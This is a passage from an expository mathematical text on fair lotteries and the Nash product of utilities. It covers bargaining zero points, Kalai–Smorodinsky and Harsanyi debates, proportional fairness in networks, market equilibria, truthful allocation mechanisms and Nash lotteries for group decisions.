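| No chance of recovery | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The first row uses Nash's zero point. This makes sense in bargaining, because A will not accept less than A could have without B. In a hospital, A would keep the whole advantage of having an alternative and still get half the chances. The second row takes that advantage into account, but it can remove A from the draw. If the alternative worked at least half the time, the product would be largest when A had no chance of the place. It would still be positive, because A could recover through the alternative.

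Moulin notes that when an organiser maximises the product, a participant always gains by raising their own zero point, as A does here and as a farm does by exaggerating its costs. He also describes a case in which nobody has a fallback: a town on a single road must choose where to build something that everyone wants nearby. Suppose the road is one kilometre long and two people live on it, at 0 and at 600 metres. If each person's utility is zero when the building is a kilometre away from them, the product is largest at 300 metres. If the zero is instead each person's worst location on the road, which for the second resident is only 600 metres away, the best location moves to 500 metres. Both choices of zero sound reasonable, and the axioms do not determine which to use.

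### Whether unchosen options should matter

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, keep efficiency, symmetry and invariance to rescaling but replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with the requirement that a person should not lose when the options improve in that person's favour. Their solution gives both people the same fraction of the most each could have had.

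For one place with no caps, this again gives A and B half each. If B's chance is capped at 0.7, maximising the product still gives half each, because neither person has reached a cap. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule instead divides the chances in proportion to the most each person could have had, which is 1 for A and 0.7 for B, so A gets 0.59 and B gets 0.41. The cap lowers B's chance even though it is above the half that B would get without it.

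That seems to favour Nash's solution if the cap is only an administrative rule, but the cap may reflect something relevant, such as the size of B's claim. In the bankruptcy experiments described earlier, maximising the product with equal weights meant paying the smaller claim in full. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would divide the same estates in proportion to the claims, which is close to what people thought a neutral arbitrator would consider fair.

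Maximising the product can also leave someone worse off when the options improve. Suppose a hospital can cure A for certain, cure B for certain, or give both a drug that has a 75% chance of curing each. Everyone agrees on the drug, which also gives the largest product. Then a new drug arrives that cures A for certain and has a 70% chance of curing B. The product rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, so maximising it means switching to the new drug, and B's chance of a cure falls from 75% to 70%. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the hospital would use the new drug 77% of the time and treat B alone the other 23%, which gives both patients a 77% chance.

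Which rule seems fairer may depend on what B compares. B does worse than before the new drug arrived, even though the drug raises B's best possible chance of a cure for every chance that A could have had before. But A gains 25 percentage points from the switch while B loses only 5, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives up most of A's gain.

### When a group prefers a lottery to every outcome

Expected-utility theory also has an independence axiom, which is unrelated to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If someone prefers X to Y, they must also prefer a lottery between X and some third outcome Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X. In his 1950 paper, Nash made the related assumption that, for an individual, a lottery between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them.

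A group that maximises the product of chances breaks this rule, because it rates giving a place to A or to B as equally good but prefers a coin toss to either. Nash does not contradict himself, because he made the assumption only about each person's own preferences. But the group does not behave like a rational individual as expected-utility theory defines one.

Harsanyi thought it should. He proved in 1955 that if every individual and society itself obey the axioms, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Under these conditions, society's utility depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. Its utility for a lottery must also be the average of its utilities for the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a lottery can be as good as its best outcome but never better. A weighted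 sum (plus a constant) has this averaging property, but a product does not.

Diamond replied in 1967 with the case of the two identical citizens. He accepted the independence axiom for individuals, who may care only about how things turn out, but rejected it for society, which also has reason to care about how it chooses. Harsanyi answered in 1975 that people who act on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than in private life.

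The disagreement matters in practice when decisions come in stages. Suppose a hospital will receive one dose of one of two drugs, with equal probability. The first cures A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the second does the reverse. If the organiser waits to see which drug arrives and then maximises the product, each patient gets a 50% chance of the dose either way, because the cure rates only multiply the product by a constant. Each patient's overall chance of a cure is then 25%, whereas planning to give each drug to the patient it suits would raise both chances to 45%. An organiser who uses the product therefore has to apply it to the whole plan, before any of the uncertainty is resolved.

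This creates a new problem, because the plan may look wrong later. Suppose that a kidney will arrive that has an even chance of suiting only B and an even chance of suiting both patients. If it suits only B, B gets it. The plan with the largest product gives the kidney to A if it suits both, since each patient then has an overall chance of one half. But if the kidney arrives and suits both, an organiser starting afresh would prefer to toss a coin. This reverses the earlier ranking of giving the kidney to A over tossing a coin, which the independence axiom forbids. Someone could exploit the organiser by charging a small fee to adopt the plan and another to abandon it.

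The best defence is to keep to the plan, which took into account B's real chance of receiving a kidney that A could not have used. The organiser has no reason to pay for a coin toss once the kidney arrives, so nobody can collect the second fee. The same reasoning explains why an organiser who has tossed a coin should accept the result. An organiser who started afresh would always prefer another toss to giving the place to the winner. On this defence, an organiser who never made a plan should do what the best plan would have required.

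Harsanyi's supporters can reply that the organiser could describe the outcomes more fully. If "A gets the kidney after B had a fair chance" is a different outcome from "A gets the kidney outright", society can value fairness and still obey the axioms. But the axioms then rule out much less, because almost any pattern of choices can satisfy them once outcomes include how they came about.

To keep to the plan, the organiser must also decide which past chances count. B may have lost three earlier lotteries for a kidney, or A may have been born with a poor chance of staying healthy. Starting the plan before those events would change both patients' chances today, and the product does not determine when the plan should start.

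## Proportional fairness, prices and markets for probability

Nash derived the product from axioms about people who can bargain. Engineers reached the same product by studying the internet, where huge numbers of senders share links of limited capacity without bargaining. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, studied simple rules by which each sender adjusts its own data rate, and proved that the rates settle at an optimum that is *proportionally fair*. (This is Frank Kelly, not the John Kelly who worked out how to bet on horses.) To test whether an allocation is proportionally fair, we compare it with each alternative and add up everyone's percentage gains and losses, multiplied by their weights.

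### Adding up percentage gains and losses

An allocation x is proportionally fair if, for every feasible alternative y,

Σ w_i (y_i − x_i) / x_i ≤ 0

Suppose the organiser thinks of moving the four patients from chances in proportion to their weights to one half each.

| Patient | Weight | Change in chance | Percentage change | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.8 to 0.5 | −37.5% | −1.5 |
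| B | 3 | 0.6 to 0.5 | −16.7% | −0.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | +25% | +0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | +150% | +1.5 |

The total is zero, as it would be for any other way of filling both places. Since w_i/x_i is 5 for every patient, the total is five times the change in the sum of the chances, and that sum stays at 2. The percentages depend on the starting point, so a total of zero doesn't make all these lotteries equally good. Moving the other way, from one half each to the proportional chances, gives a total of +2, so equal chances fail the test.

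When caps bind, the total can be negative. The five applicants for three places, with weights of 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1, had chances of (1, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Moving 0.1 from Kim to Mia lowers Kim's chance by 10%, which counts as −1 at a weight of 10, and raises Mia's by 20%, which counts as +0.4 at a weight of 2. The total is −0.6. Giving all five a chance of 0.6 instead would make the total −3.2. Moving chance between Mia, Noor and Omar, who are all below the cap, still gives a total of zero.

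Percentages have the advantage of not depending on anyone's units. They also give a lot of importance to small chances. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is the same percentage gain as a rise from one half to certainty, and an organiser who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the criterion.

### Why the test picks out the largest product

Let x and y now stand for either chances or expected utilities. If x is proportionally fair, the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, with z = y_i/x_i, gives

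Σ w_i log(y_i / x_i) ≤ Σ w_i (y_i − x_i) / x_i ≤ 0

so no alternative has a larger weighted product.

Conversely, suppose the feasible set is convex and x has the largest weighted product. As in the argument about Shapley's scale, mixing in a small probability of any feasible y changes the weighted sum of logarithms at an initial rate of Σ w_i (y_i − x_i)/x_i. This rate cannot be positive because x maximises this sum, so x is proportionally fair.

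Only the second half needs convexity, and it can fail without it. Suppose a hospital has to choose one of two drugs for patients A and B, who have equal weights. The first cures A 80% of the time and B 40%, and the second cures A 40% and B 70%. Switching from the first to the second lowers A's chance of a cure by 50% and raises B's by 75%. Switching back raises A's by 100% and lowers B's by 43%. The percentage changes have a positive total in both cases, so neither drug passes the test, although the first has the larger product. If the hospital can draw lots, it can choose the first drug with probability two thirds, which gives A a 67% chance of a cure and B 50%. The percentage changes from switching to either drug outright then add up to zero.

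### Buying probability at one price

The multiplier λ from the formula for the chances can be read as a price. Give each person a budget of w_i in artificial money, which is useless for anything else, and let everyone buy probability at the same price. Someone with no cap spends the whole budget and gets w_i/λ. The four patients have 10 units of money in total and there are two places, so exactly two places are sold at a price of 5. A spends 4 units on a chance of 0.8, and D spends 1 unit on a chance of 0.2.

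The five applicants have 20 units of money for three places, so a first guess at the price is 6.67 per place. At that price Kim's 10 units would buy 1.5 places, but Kim can use only one. The other four can afford 1.5 places between them, so half a place remains unsold. The price has to fall to 4, the inverse of the water level. Kim and Lee then each pay 4 for a guaranteed place, leaving Kim with 6 units and Lee with 2, while Mia, Noor and Omar spend everything. The 8 unspent units correspond to extra weight, which does not raise a person's chance once it has reached the cap.

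A network can set the price without anyone calculating it. Suppose sender i raises its rate by w_i at every step and cuts it by the current rate times a congestion signal from the links it uses. The rate stops changing when the increase equals the cut, so it settles at w_i divided by the signal, and the signal therefore acts as the price.

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, discuss a network with two bottleneck links and three connections. One connection runs over both links, and each of the others uses only one. If each link has a capacity of 1 and the weights are equal, the product is largest when the long connection gets 1/3 and the short ones get 2/3 each. These numbers match the earlier example, in which person 1's chance and either other person's chance could add up to at most 1. They follow from a price of 1.5 per unit of data rate on each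 link. A short connection gets 1/1.5 = 2/3, while the long one pays 3 per unit for both links and gets 1/3. Mo and Walrand say it is controversial which division is fair here. The long connection gets less than the others, but it also uses twice as much capacity for every unit it sends.

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, describe how Czechoslovakia used a market with artificial money to privatise its state-owned firms in the early 1990s. Citizens could buy 1,000 vouchers for about $35, a fifth of the average monthly salary, and bid them for shares in 1,491 firms. Over 90% of those eligible took part. Cole and colleagues think the proportionally fair allocation would have suited this case well, because it produces both a fair division and market prices.

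### How much the size of a benefit should count

The product, the sum and the minimum belong to one family. Mo and Walrand replace the logarithm of each person's result x with

x^(1−α) / (1 − α)

where α is a number that the organiser chooses. At α = 0 this is x itself, so the organiser maximises the weighted sum. At α = 1 the formula breaks down, because it divides by zero, and the logarithm takes its place. As α grows, the best allocation approaches the one that makes the lowest result as high as possible. Mo and Walrand prove that maximising the total is equivalent to a version of the percentage test with x_i^α in the denominator instead of x_i.

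The number α measures aversion to inequality. If two people have equal weights and one has twice the expected utility of the other, a small gain in utility counts 2^α times as much when it goes to the person with less. That is about 1.4 times as much at α = 1/2, twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2.

Suppose a place is worth s_i to person i and no place is worth 0. The organiser maximises

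Σ w_i (s_i p_i)^(1−α) / (1 − α)

while the chances add up to k. The slope with respect to p_i is w_i s_i^(1−α) p_i^(−α), and as before it has to equal the same number λ for everyone below their cap. Solving for p_i gives

p_i = (w_i s_i^(1−α) / λ)^(1/α)

Chances are therefore proportional to (w_i s_i^(1−α))^(1/α). If someone reaches a cap, water-filling works as usual, with this quantity in place of the weight.

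| α | Chances of A, B, C, D (weights 4, 3, 2, 1; equal benefits) | Chances of two people with benefits of 30 and 15 (one place, equal weights) | Their expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 30, 0 |
| 1/2 | 1, 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 | 0.67, 0.33 | 20, 5 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 15, 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.65, 0.56, 0.46, 0.33 | 0.41, 0.59 | 12.4, 8.8 |
| Very large | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.67 | 10, 10 |

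A person who benefits more gets a larger chance when α is below 1 and a smaller one when α is above 1. In the second case, a small chance of a large benefit already gives them as much expected utility as the others have. At α = 1 the exponent on s_i is zero, so the size of the benefit doesn't affect the chance. The row for α = 1/2 is Segal's square-root rule, which some writers on ethics prefer because it gives larger chances to people who benefit more.

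For any α other than 1, the chances also depend on people's units, which is consistent with Moulin's result about the product. If we change one person's units so that their utilities double, the formula multiplies their share relative to everyone else's by 2^((1−α)/α), which is 2 at α = 1/2 and about 0.71 at α = 2.

The effect of the weights also depends on α. A has four times D's weight, which gives A four times D's chance at α = 1, sixteen times at α = 1/2 (before the cap) and only twice at α = 2. When α is very large, the weights have almost no effect. An organiser who chose weights for the product and then changes α will therefore change how much each person counts, unless the weights are adjusted too.

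The choice of function makes no difference when everyone has the same weight and the same benefit. Mo and Walrand point out that connections with equal weights on a single link get equal shares under any increasing function that curves downwards. In their two-link network, however, the long connection's share rises with α, from 0.2 at α = 1/2 to 0.33 at α = 1, 0.41 at α = 2 and nearly 0.5 when α is very large, while the total data rate falls from 1.8 to 1.5.

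### Several kinds of good

So far there has been only one kind of place to share out. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two kinds of good. A daycare centre has two packs of chocolates and two packs of gummy bears. Alice values a pack of chocolates at 100 and a pack of gummy bears at 15, while Bob values them at 1 and 10. Maximising the sum of their utilities gives Alice everything. The product is largest when Alice gets both packs of chocolates and Bob gets both packs of gummy bears, with utilities of 200 and 20. The children can share packs in this example, but a fraction of a pack can also represent a chance of getting a whole one.

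This example shows how proportional fairness differs from *proportionality*, a standard that economists use in fair division. Proportionality requires only that each person gets at least their share of the total by their own valuation. With equal weights, each child should get at least half of what all four packs are worth to that child. Giving each child one pack of each kind meets this standard, with utilities of 115 for Alice and 11 for Bob. But switching to the allocation that maximises the product would raise Alice's utility by 74% and Bob's by 82%, so the even split is proportional without being proportionally fair.

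Cole and colleagues note that proportionality is much weaker and follows from proportional fairness. The proof takes one line. Let V_i be the value to person i of everything there is, and compare the proportionally fair allocation with giving everything to person i. Everyone else loses 100%, so the test requires

w_i (V_i − u_i) / u_i − (W − w_i) ≤ 0

which rearranges to u_i ≥ (w_i/W) V_i. With a single good and no caps, the guaranteed shares add up to the whole supply, so each person gets exactly that share and the two standards agree.

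The market also extends to several goods. Let x_ij be person i's amount of good j, v_ij its value to them per unit, and P_j the price of good j, which comes from the limit on its supply. At the largest weighted product,

w_i v_ij / u_i ≤ P_j, with equality whenever person i gets some of good j

Multiplying the equality by x_ij and adding up over the goods shows that person i spends exactly w_i. The condition also means that everyone buys only the goods that give them the most value per unit of money. When everyone spends their whole budget on the best goods they can afford and everything sells, the prices and purchases form a *competitive equilibrium*. Economists call this way of computing one the Eisenberg–Gale program, after a 1959 paper. In the daycare centre, each child has a budget of 1 and each pack costs 0.5. Alice gets 200 units of value per unit of money from chocolates and 30 from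 gummy bears, so she buys only chocolates.

When budgets are equal, nobody envies anyone else, since each person could have bought what any other person has. When budgets are unequal, someone with half of another person's budget could still have bought half of that person's goods.

### When each person gets exactly one

Many lotteries with several kinds of good give each person exactly one, such as a school place or a room, so each person's chances across the goods must add up to 1. Panageas, Tröbst and Vazirani (2021), in *Combinatorial Algorithms for Matching Markets via Nash Bargaining*, point out that under this limit, maximising the product and using a market can give different results.

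Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the market version in 1979. *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Liu, Tao and Yan, 2026) describes a market in which everyone has an artificial budget of one and faces the same prices. Each person picks the best lottery they can afford among those whose chances add up to one, and the prices must make total demand match supply. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such prices always exist. Nobody envies another person's lottery, because they could have bought it with their own budget. If people pick the cheapest of their equally good lotteries, the result is also efficient, meaning that no other allocation would help someone without hurting someone else.

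Suppose Ruth and Sam each need a school place, and a near school and a far school have one place each. Ruth values the near school at 1 and the far one at 0, while Sam values them at 2 and 1. If Ruth gets the near school with probability x, her expected utility is x and Sam's is 2(1 − x) + x = 2 − x. The product x(2 − x) is largest when x is 1, so Ruth is certain to get the near school and Sam the far one. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's market, the near school costs 2, the far one is free, and each child has a half chance of getting each school.

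Sam envies Ruth when the product is maximised, because he would get twice as much from her place as from his own. Panageas and colleagues' analysis of prices explains why he cannot buy it. When each person's chances must add up to one, the product corresponds to a market in which person i pays an extra amount q_i on every good. Ruth and Sam have equal budgets. Ruth pays nothing extra, so the near school costs her 1 and the far one 0. Sam pays an extra 1 for each, so they cost him 2 and 1.

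The case for sending Sam to the far school is that he can benefit from it and Ruth cannot. But his utility of 1 there is measured from having no school, which is not an option. If we set his zero at the far school instead, his utilities become 1 and 0, the same as Ruth's, and maximising the product gives a coin toss. The market gives a coin toss with either zero, because adding the same amount to the value of every school does not change which lottery Sam prefers. Hosseini and Vazirani (2021), in *Nash-Bargaining-Based Models for Matching Markets*, use this difference to show that neither rule is a special case of the other. An organiser who assigns everyone a place and maximises the product is therefore relying heavily on a zero point, having no school, that nobody will experience.

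Tröbst and Vazirani (2024), in *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets*, prove that with equal weights nobody values another person's lottery at more than twice their own, so envy cannot get worse than Sam's. The percentage test gives a quick proof. Suppose one person values another's lottery at *a* times their own, and the two swap. The first person gains (*a* − 1) × 100%, and the second loses at most 100%. The test requires the total change to be at most zero, so *a* is at most 2. With unequal weights, the same argument gives a limit of 1 plus the ratio of the other person's weight to the envious person's, so D might value A's lottery at up to five times D's own.

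Maximising the product can also leave someone worse off than an equal lottery over all the places, which would give Sam 1.5. Hosseini and Vazirani report that each person gets at least 1/(2n) of their total value for all n goods, which is half of what an equal lottery would give them.

Hosseini and Vazirani accept these drawbacks because the product is far easier to compute. They solved problems with up to 20,000 people and goods in minutes, whereas exact methods for the market were impractical beyond about ten. Tröbst and Vazirani prove that finding any lottery that is both efficient and free of envy is PPAD-hard, whether or not it uses prices, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

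Liu and colleagues have since shown that finding the market's exact equilibrium is equivalent in difficulty to finding an exact equilibrium of a general three-player game. Even an approximate equilibrium is hard to find if the permitted error is small enough. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of about 0.0755, on a scale where each person's worst good is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. Nobody can gain more than that by switching to a lottery within the budget, and nobody overspends by more than about 7.6%. An earlier version had an error bound of 0.37. An organiser who cares more about avoiding envy than about exactness therefore has a better alternative to maximising the product than Hosseini and Vazirani had in 2021.

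### What honesty costs

When there is only one kind of place, nobody can gain by misreporting how much they want it, because the size of the benefit doesn't affect anyone's chances. Someone can gain by lying when there are several kinds. If Sam claims that the far school is worthless to him, his report has the same form as Ruth's, and maximising the product gives each of them a half chance of the near school. His true expected utility rises from 1 to 1.5.

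Tröbst and Vazirani extend this example to n people, n − 1 good schools and one bad one. With four people, the person in Sam's position raises their utility from 1 to 1.75 by lying, and the gain approaches a factor of 2 as n grows. They prove that no lie can more than double a person's utility. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's market, the advantage of lying disappears when there are many people of each type, but it can be large in small groups.

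A 1990 theorem by Lin Zhou, cited in *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019), shows that no rule for assigning one good to each person can be efficient, treat people symmetrically and make honesty everyone's best policy. One response is to ask people only to rank the goods. But Tröbst and Vazirani cite cases where everyone ranks the goods the same way. In these cases, a rule based only on rankings would give everyone equal chances, although another envy-free lottery would raise everyone's expected utility by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n.

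A person can also gain by lying when there is no limit of one good each. Suppose Alice claims to value gummy bears nine times as much as chocolates. Bob's preference for gummy bears is still stronger, at ten to one, so maximising the product gives Alice both packs of chocolates and 0.89 of a pack of gummy bears. Her true utility rises from 200 to 213, and Bob's falls from 20 to 11.

Cole and colleagues' *partial allocation mechanism* removes the temptation by throwing some of the goods away:

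1. Find the allocation x that maximises the weighted product of the reported utilities.
2. For each person i, find the allocation that would maximise the weighted product of the others' utilities if person i were absent.
3. Give person i only a fraction f_i of what they get in x, and discard the rest.

If u_j is person j's utility in x, and u'_j is what they would have if person i were absent, the fraction is

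f_i = (Π u_j^(w_j) / Π u'_j^(w_j))^(1/w_i)

where both products leave out person i. The more a person's presence costs the others, the smaller their fraction. Person i ends up with f_i u_i, and raising this to the power w_i gives the weighted product of everyone's utilities in x, divided by a number that person i's report cannot affect. Person i therefore wants the weighted product, with their own true utility in it, to be as large as possible. An honest report makes the mechanism maximise exactly that.

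If both children are honest, Alice keeps 20/22 of her chocolates, because Bob would have had 22 instead of 20 without her. Bob keeps 200/230 of his gummy bears. Their utilities are 182 and 17. If Alice tells the lie described above, Bob's utility falls to 11, the fraction she keeps drops to about one half, and her utility is only 108.

The fraction is never below 1/e, or about 0.368, and the percentage test again shows why. Removing person i costs that person 100%, so the others' percentage gains, multiplied by their weights, can add up to at most w_i. Call the gains d_j. Since log(1 + d_j) is at most d_j,

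log(1 / f_i) = (1/w_i) Σ w_j log(1 + d_j) ≤ (1/w_i) Σ w_j d_j ≤ 1

Cole and colleagues also prove that no mechanism that makes honesty each person's best strategy can guarantee everyone more than (n + 1)/(2n) of their proportionally fair utility, where n is the number of people. This limit is three quarters for two people and approaches one half for large groups, so their mechanism's guarantee is not far from the best possible. When people have equal weights and their values add up over the goods, the mechanism leaves no one envious of another person's share.

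The mechanism discards the most when people would have no reason to lie even if it discarded nothing. Suppose two people with equal weights share one good. Each would get all of it without the other, so each keeps only half of their proportionally fair share. Each person gets a quarter of the good, and the mechanism discards half. When many people want every good, a different mechanism from the same paper does much better. If everyone has a budget of 1, it guarantees each person a fraction of their proportionally fair utility equal to the lowest value of P_j/⌈P_j⌉ over the goods, where P_j is the price of good j and ⌈P_j⌉ is that price rounded up to a whole number. If every price is above 100, everyone gets over 99% of their proportionally fair utility.

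In a lottery, discarding part of someone's share means that they sometimes get nothing. Abebe and colleagues consider this unacceptable for housing, because some people would be homeless while houses stood empty. They instead pick half the people at random and apply partial allocation to those people's gains over an equal lottery for all the houses. A person who would have lost part of their share then falls back towards the equal lottery rather than towards nothing. The remaining chances go to the other half, and the process repeats.

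This rule assigns everyone a house and makes it best for people to report their preferences honestly, but its guarantee is weak. Each person gets at least 1/(4eρ) of the utility they would get from maximising the product, measured from the same zero point, where ρ measures how much the departure of some people can hurt those who remain. Even if ρ is 1, that is only about 9%. In a lottery for identical places, nobody's chance falls when an applicant withdraws, but Abebe and colleagues prove that when the goods differ and each person gets one, a departure can make someone worse off. In contrived cases ρ grows faster than any power of log n, though more slowly than any power of n. For rules that use only rankings, the worst case gets worse in proportion to n.

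### Fair before the draw and after it

When people can receive several whole goods, a well-designed draw can avoid lopsided results, such as one randomly chosen person getting everything. For example, if two people each have a 50% chance of getting each of four identical goods, the organiser can always give them two each.

Freeman and colleagues prove that there is always a lottery in which nobody prefers another person's chances before the draw and every possible outcome is *envy-free up to one good*. This means that if one person envies another after the draw, removing a single good from the other person's bundle would end the envy. Their method imagines that everyone eats their favourite remaining good at the same speed, and the share of a good that each person eats becomes their chance of getting it. The method then turns these chances into a lottery over outcomes that are all envy-free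 up to one good.

Freeman and colleagues prove that in some cases no lottery can be free of envy beforehand and always produce an outcome that is both envy-free up to one good and strongly efficient. An outcome is strongly efficient if not even a lottery could improve on it without hurting someone. When people have equal weights and no limit on how much they receive, the chances that maximise the product are efficient and free of envy, and every outcome of the draw is strongly efficient. So in the cases Freeman and colleagues found, however the organiser runs the draw, it will sometimes leave one person envying another by more than one good.

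Freeman and colleagues show that a lottery can be designed so that every outcome still meets two weaker standards. The first is that each person would have their proportional share if they received at most one more good. The second is that envy would end if we took one good from the envied person and gave one to the envious person. For a community that divides several goods among its members, this is a modest loss of fairness in exchange for an efficient lottery.

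None of these standards constrains a lottery in which nobody can win more than one place. If C loses and envies A's place, removing that place leaves A with nothing for C to envy. All six pairs of patients pass, including C and D.

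## Lotteries over outcomes that several people share

In the lotteries so far, each place went to one person. When a club picks an evening for its meetings, one evening can suit several members, so a member's chance of a suitable evening can rise without anyone else's falling. The *Nash lottery* applies the product to this kind of choice. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) describes a version in which each person rates every option from 0 to 100, and the method gives the options the probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected ratings.

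If option x has probability q_x and is worth u_i(x) to person i, then person i's expected utility is U_i = Σ q_x u_i(x), summed over the options. The Nash lottery maximises Σ log U_i, summed over people. If people have different weights, each person's logarithm is multiplied by their weight, as before. Often it is enough to know which options each person likes, with u_i(x) equal to 1 if person i likes option x and 0 otherwise. U_i is then the probability that the lottery picks an option person i likes.

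Suppose four members choose between evenings a and b. Person 1 can come only on a, person 2 can come on either, and persons 3 and 4 can come only on b. If a has probability q, the product is

q × 1 × (1 − q) × (1 − q)

This is largest when q is 1/3, so a gets 1/3 and b gets 2/3. Person 2 is happy either way, so they don't affect the result. Instead of drawing lots, the club could meet on a every third week. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) note in *Fair mixing* that the same mathematics covers shares of time or money, such as a television channel's hours in each language.

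### Separate groups and compromises

If people fall into groups that each like only one option, the sum of logarithms is Σ n_g log q_g, where n_g is the size of group g and q_g is the probability of the option it likes. This is the original problem with one place and the group sizes as weights, so each option's probability is its group's share of the population. With groups of 55, 25 and 20 people, the options get probabilities of 55%, 25% and 20%. Leximin would give each option a probability of one third, however many people liked it.

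Aziz and colleagues prove in *Fair mixing* that the result also holds when members of a group disagree, as long as no option appeals to people from different groups. Each group gets probability in proportion to its size and divides it as if it were the only group.

Now add a compromise that the first two groups like, but less than their favourites. To see when it wins, apply the percentage test from the previous section to a switch from the lottery to a single option x. The lottery is the best one exactly when every option satisfies

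Σ u_i(x) / U_i ≤ n

where n is the number of people. Options with a positive probability must reach n exactly, because the average of the left-hand side, weighted by the options' probabilities, is always n.

Suppose each member of the first two groups values their favourite at 1 and the compromise at v. If the compromise gets the two groups' combined 80%, each member has an expected utility of 0.8v. The first group's favourite passes the test if 55/(0.8v) is at most 100, so v must be at least 55/80, or about 0.69. The compromise then gets the full 80%, but if v is slightly lower, some of that share goes to the larger group's favourite.

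| Value of the compromise | First favourite | Second favourite | Compromise | Third favourite | Expected utility, first and second groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 55% | 25% | 0 | 20% | 0.55 and 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 17.5% | 0 | 62.5% | 20% | 0.55 and 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.64 and 0.64 |

If an option worth 0.7 to all 100 people were added, it would win with certainty, even against a compromise worth 0.8 to the first two groups. Under majority voting, the first group could impose its favourite.

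These figures assume honest ratings. Heitzig and colleagues conjecture that the groups could also reach such compromises with strategic ballots that no group or alliance of groups would want to change. They prove this only for a different method of their own, MaxParC.

### Computing the lottery by moving votes

With more options, there is usually no formula for the answer. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, describe a simple procedure that Thomas Cover published in 1984 for choosing a portfolio of shares:

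1. Give every option a positive probability to start with.
2. Let each person divide a vote of 1/n among the options, in proportion to how much each option contributes to their current expected utility.
3. Add up the votes for each option to get its new probability, and go back to step 2.

In the club, outcomes *a* and *b* each start with probability one half. Person 1 always gives a vote of 0.25 to *a*, and persons 3 and 4 together give 0.5 to *b*. Person 2 splits a vote of 0.25 between *a* and *b* in proportion to their current probabilities.

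| Round | Probability of a | Person 2's vote for a | New probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.344 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.086 | 0.336 |

The new probability of a is 1/4 plus a quarter of the old one, so each round divides the distance from 1/3 by four.

In general, each round multiplies q_x by m_x = (1/n) Σ u_i(x)/U_i, which is the left-hand side of the test above divided by n. Options that fail the test gain probability, and the others lose it or stay the same. To see why the product never falls, write q'_x for the new probabilities and U'_i for the new expected utilities. The ratio U'_i/U_i is an average of the multipliers m_x, in which each option counts by its share of person i's utility. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Adding up over everyone gives

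(1/n) Σ log(U'_i / U_i) ≥ Σ q'_x log(q'_x / q_x)

The right-hand side is the relative entropy of the new probabilities from the old, which is never negative.

We can also use the multipliers to decide when to stop, because the maximum geometric mean of people's utilities is at most the current value times the largest multiplier. When a has probability 0.344, the multipliers are 0.977 for a and 1.012 for b, so the geometric mean is within 1.2% of its maximum.

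In Cover's setting, the options correspond to stocks, the people to equally likely states of the market, and U_i to the factor by which the investor's money grows in state i. Brandl and colleagues point out that maximising the product is the Kelly criterion, which the gambler followed at the race track.

The exact probabilities may be irrational. If four people respectively like a and b, a and c, b and c, and only c, then a and b each get probability (7 − √17)/16, or about 18%, and c gets the other 64%. Several lotteries may also tie. If the four people instead like a and c, a and d, b and c, and b and d, the organiser can toss a coin either between a and b or between c and d. Each person's expected utility is the same in all the tied lotteries.

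### What groups can count on

The test Σ u_i(x)/U_i ≤ n implies several guarantees for groups. The first is *average fair share*: if s people all like some option x, their average chance of a liked outcome must be at least s/n. Each of them has u_i(x) = 1, so the test implies that Σ 1/U_i over the group is at most n. The average of several positive numbers is never less than their count divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so the average of U_i over the group is at least s/n.

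In the club, persons 2, 3 and 4 all like b and make up three quarters of the members. Their chances of 1, 2/3 and 2/3 average 0.78. Average fair share alone would allow any probability for a between 1/4 and 3/8. It can be much more restrictive. Suppose five people like a and b, a and c, b and d, c and d, and d alone. The first two people share a, so their chances must total at least 4/5. The last three share d, so theirs must total at least 9/5. Adding up the two conditions gives

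2q_a + 2q_b + 2q_c + 3q_d ≥ 13/5

The left-hand side is 2 + q_d, so q_d must be at least 3/5. The first condition then requires q_a to be 2/5, so b and c have probability zero. The resulting lottery is also the Nash lottery.

A group's average can be high even if one member does badly. Person 1 in the club, for example, has only a 1/3 chance although half the members like a. The *core* protects groups differently. Suppose a group of s people can take s/n of the probability and use it for any lottery it chooses, counting the rest as worthless. A lottery is in the core if no group could use its share to make one of its members better off without making another of its members worse off.

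Suppose the first of four people likes only outcome a, the second likes a and b, the third likes only b, and the fourth likes only c. A lottery that gives a and b 35% each and c 30% satisfies average fair share. But the first three people could take three quarters of the probability and divide it equally between a and b, which would raise their chances of getting an outcome they like from 35%, 70% and 35% to 37.5%, 75% and 37.5%. The Nash lottery already gives a and b 37.5% each.

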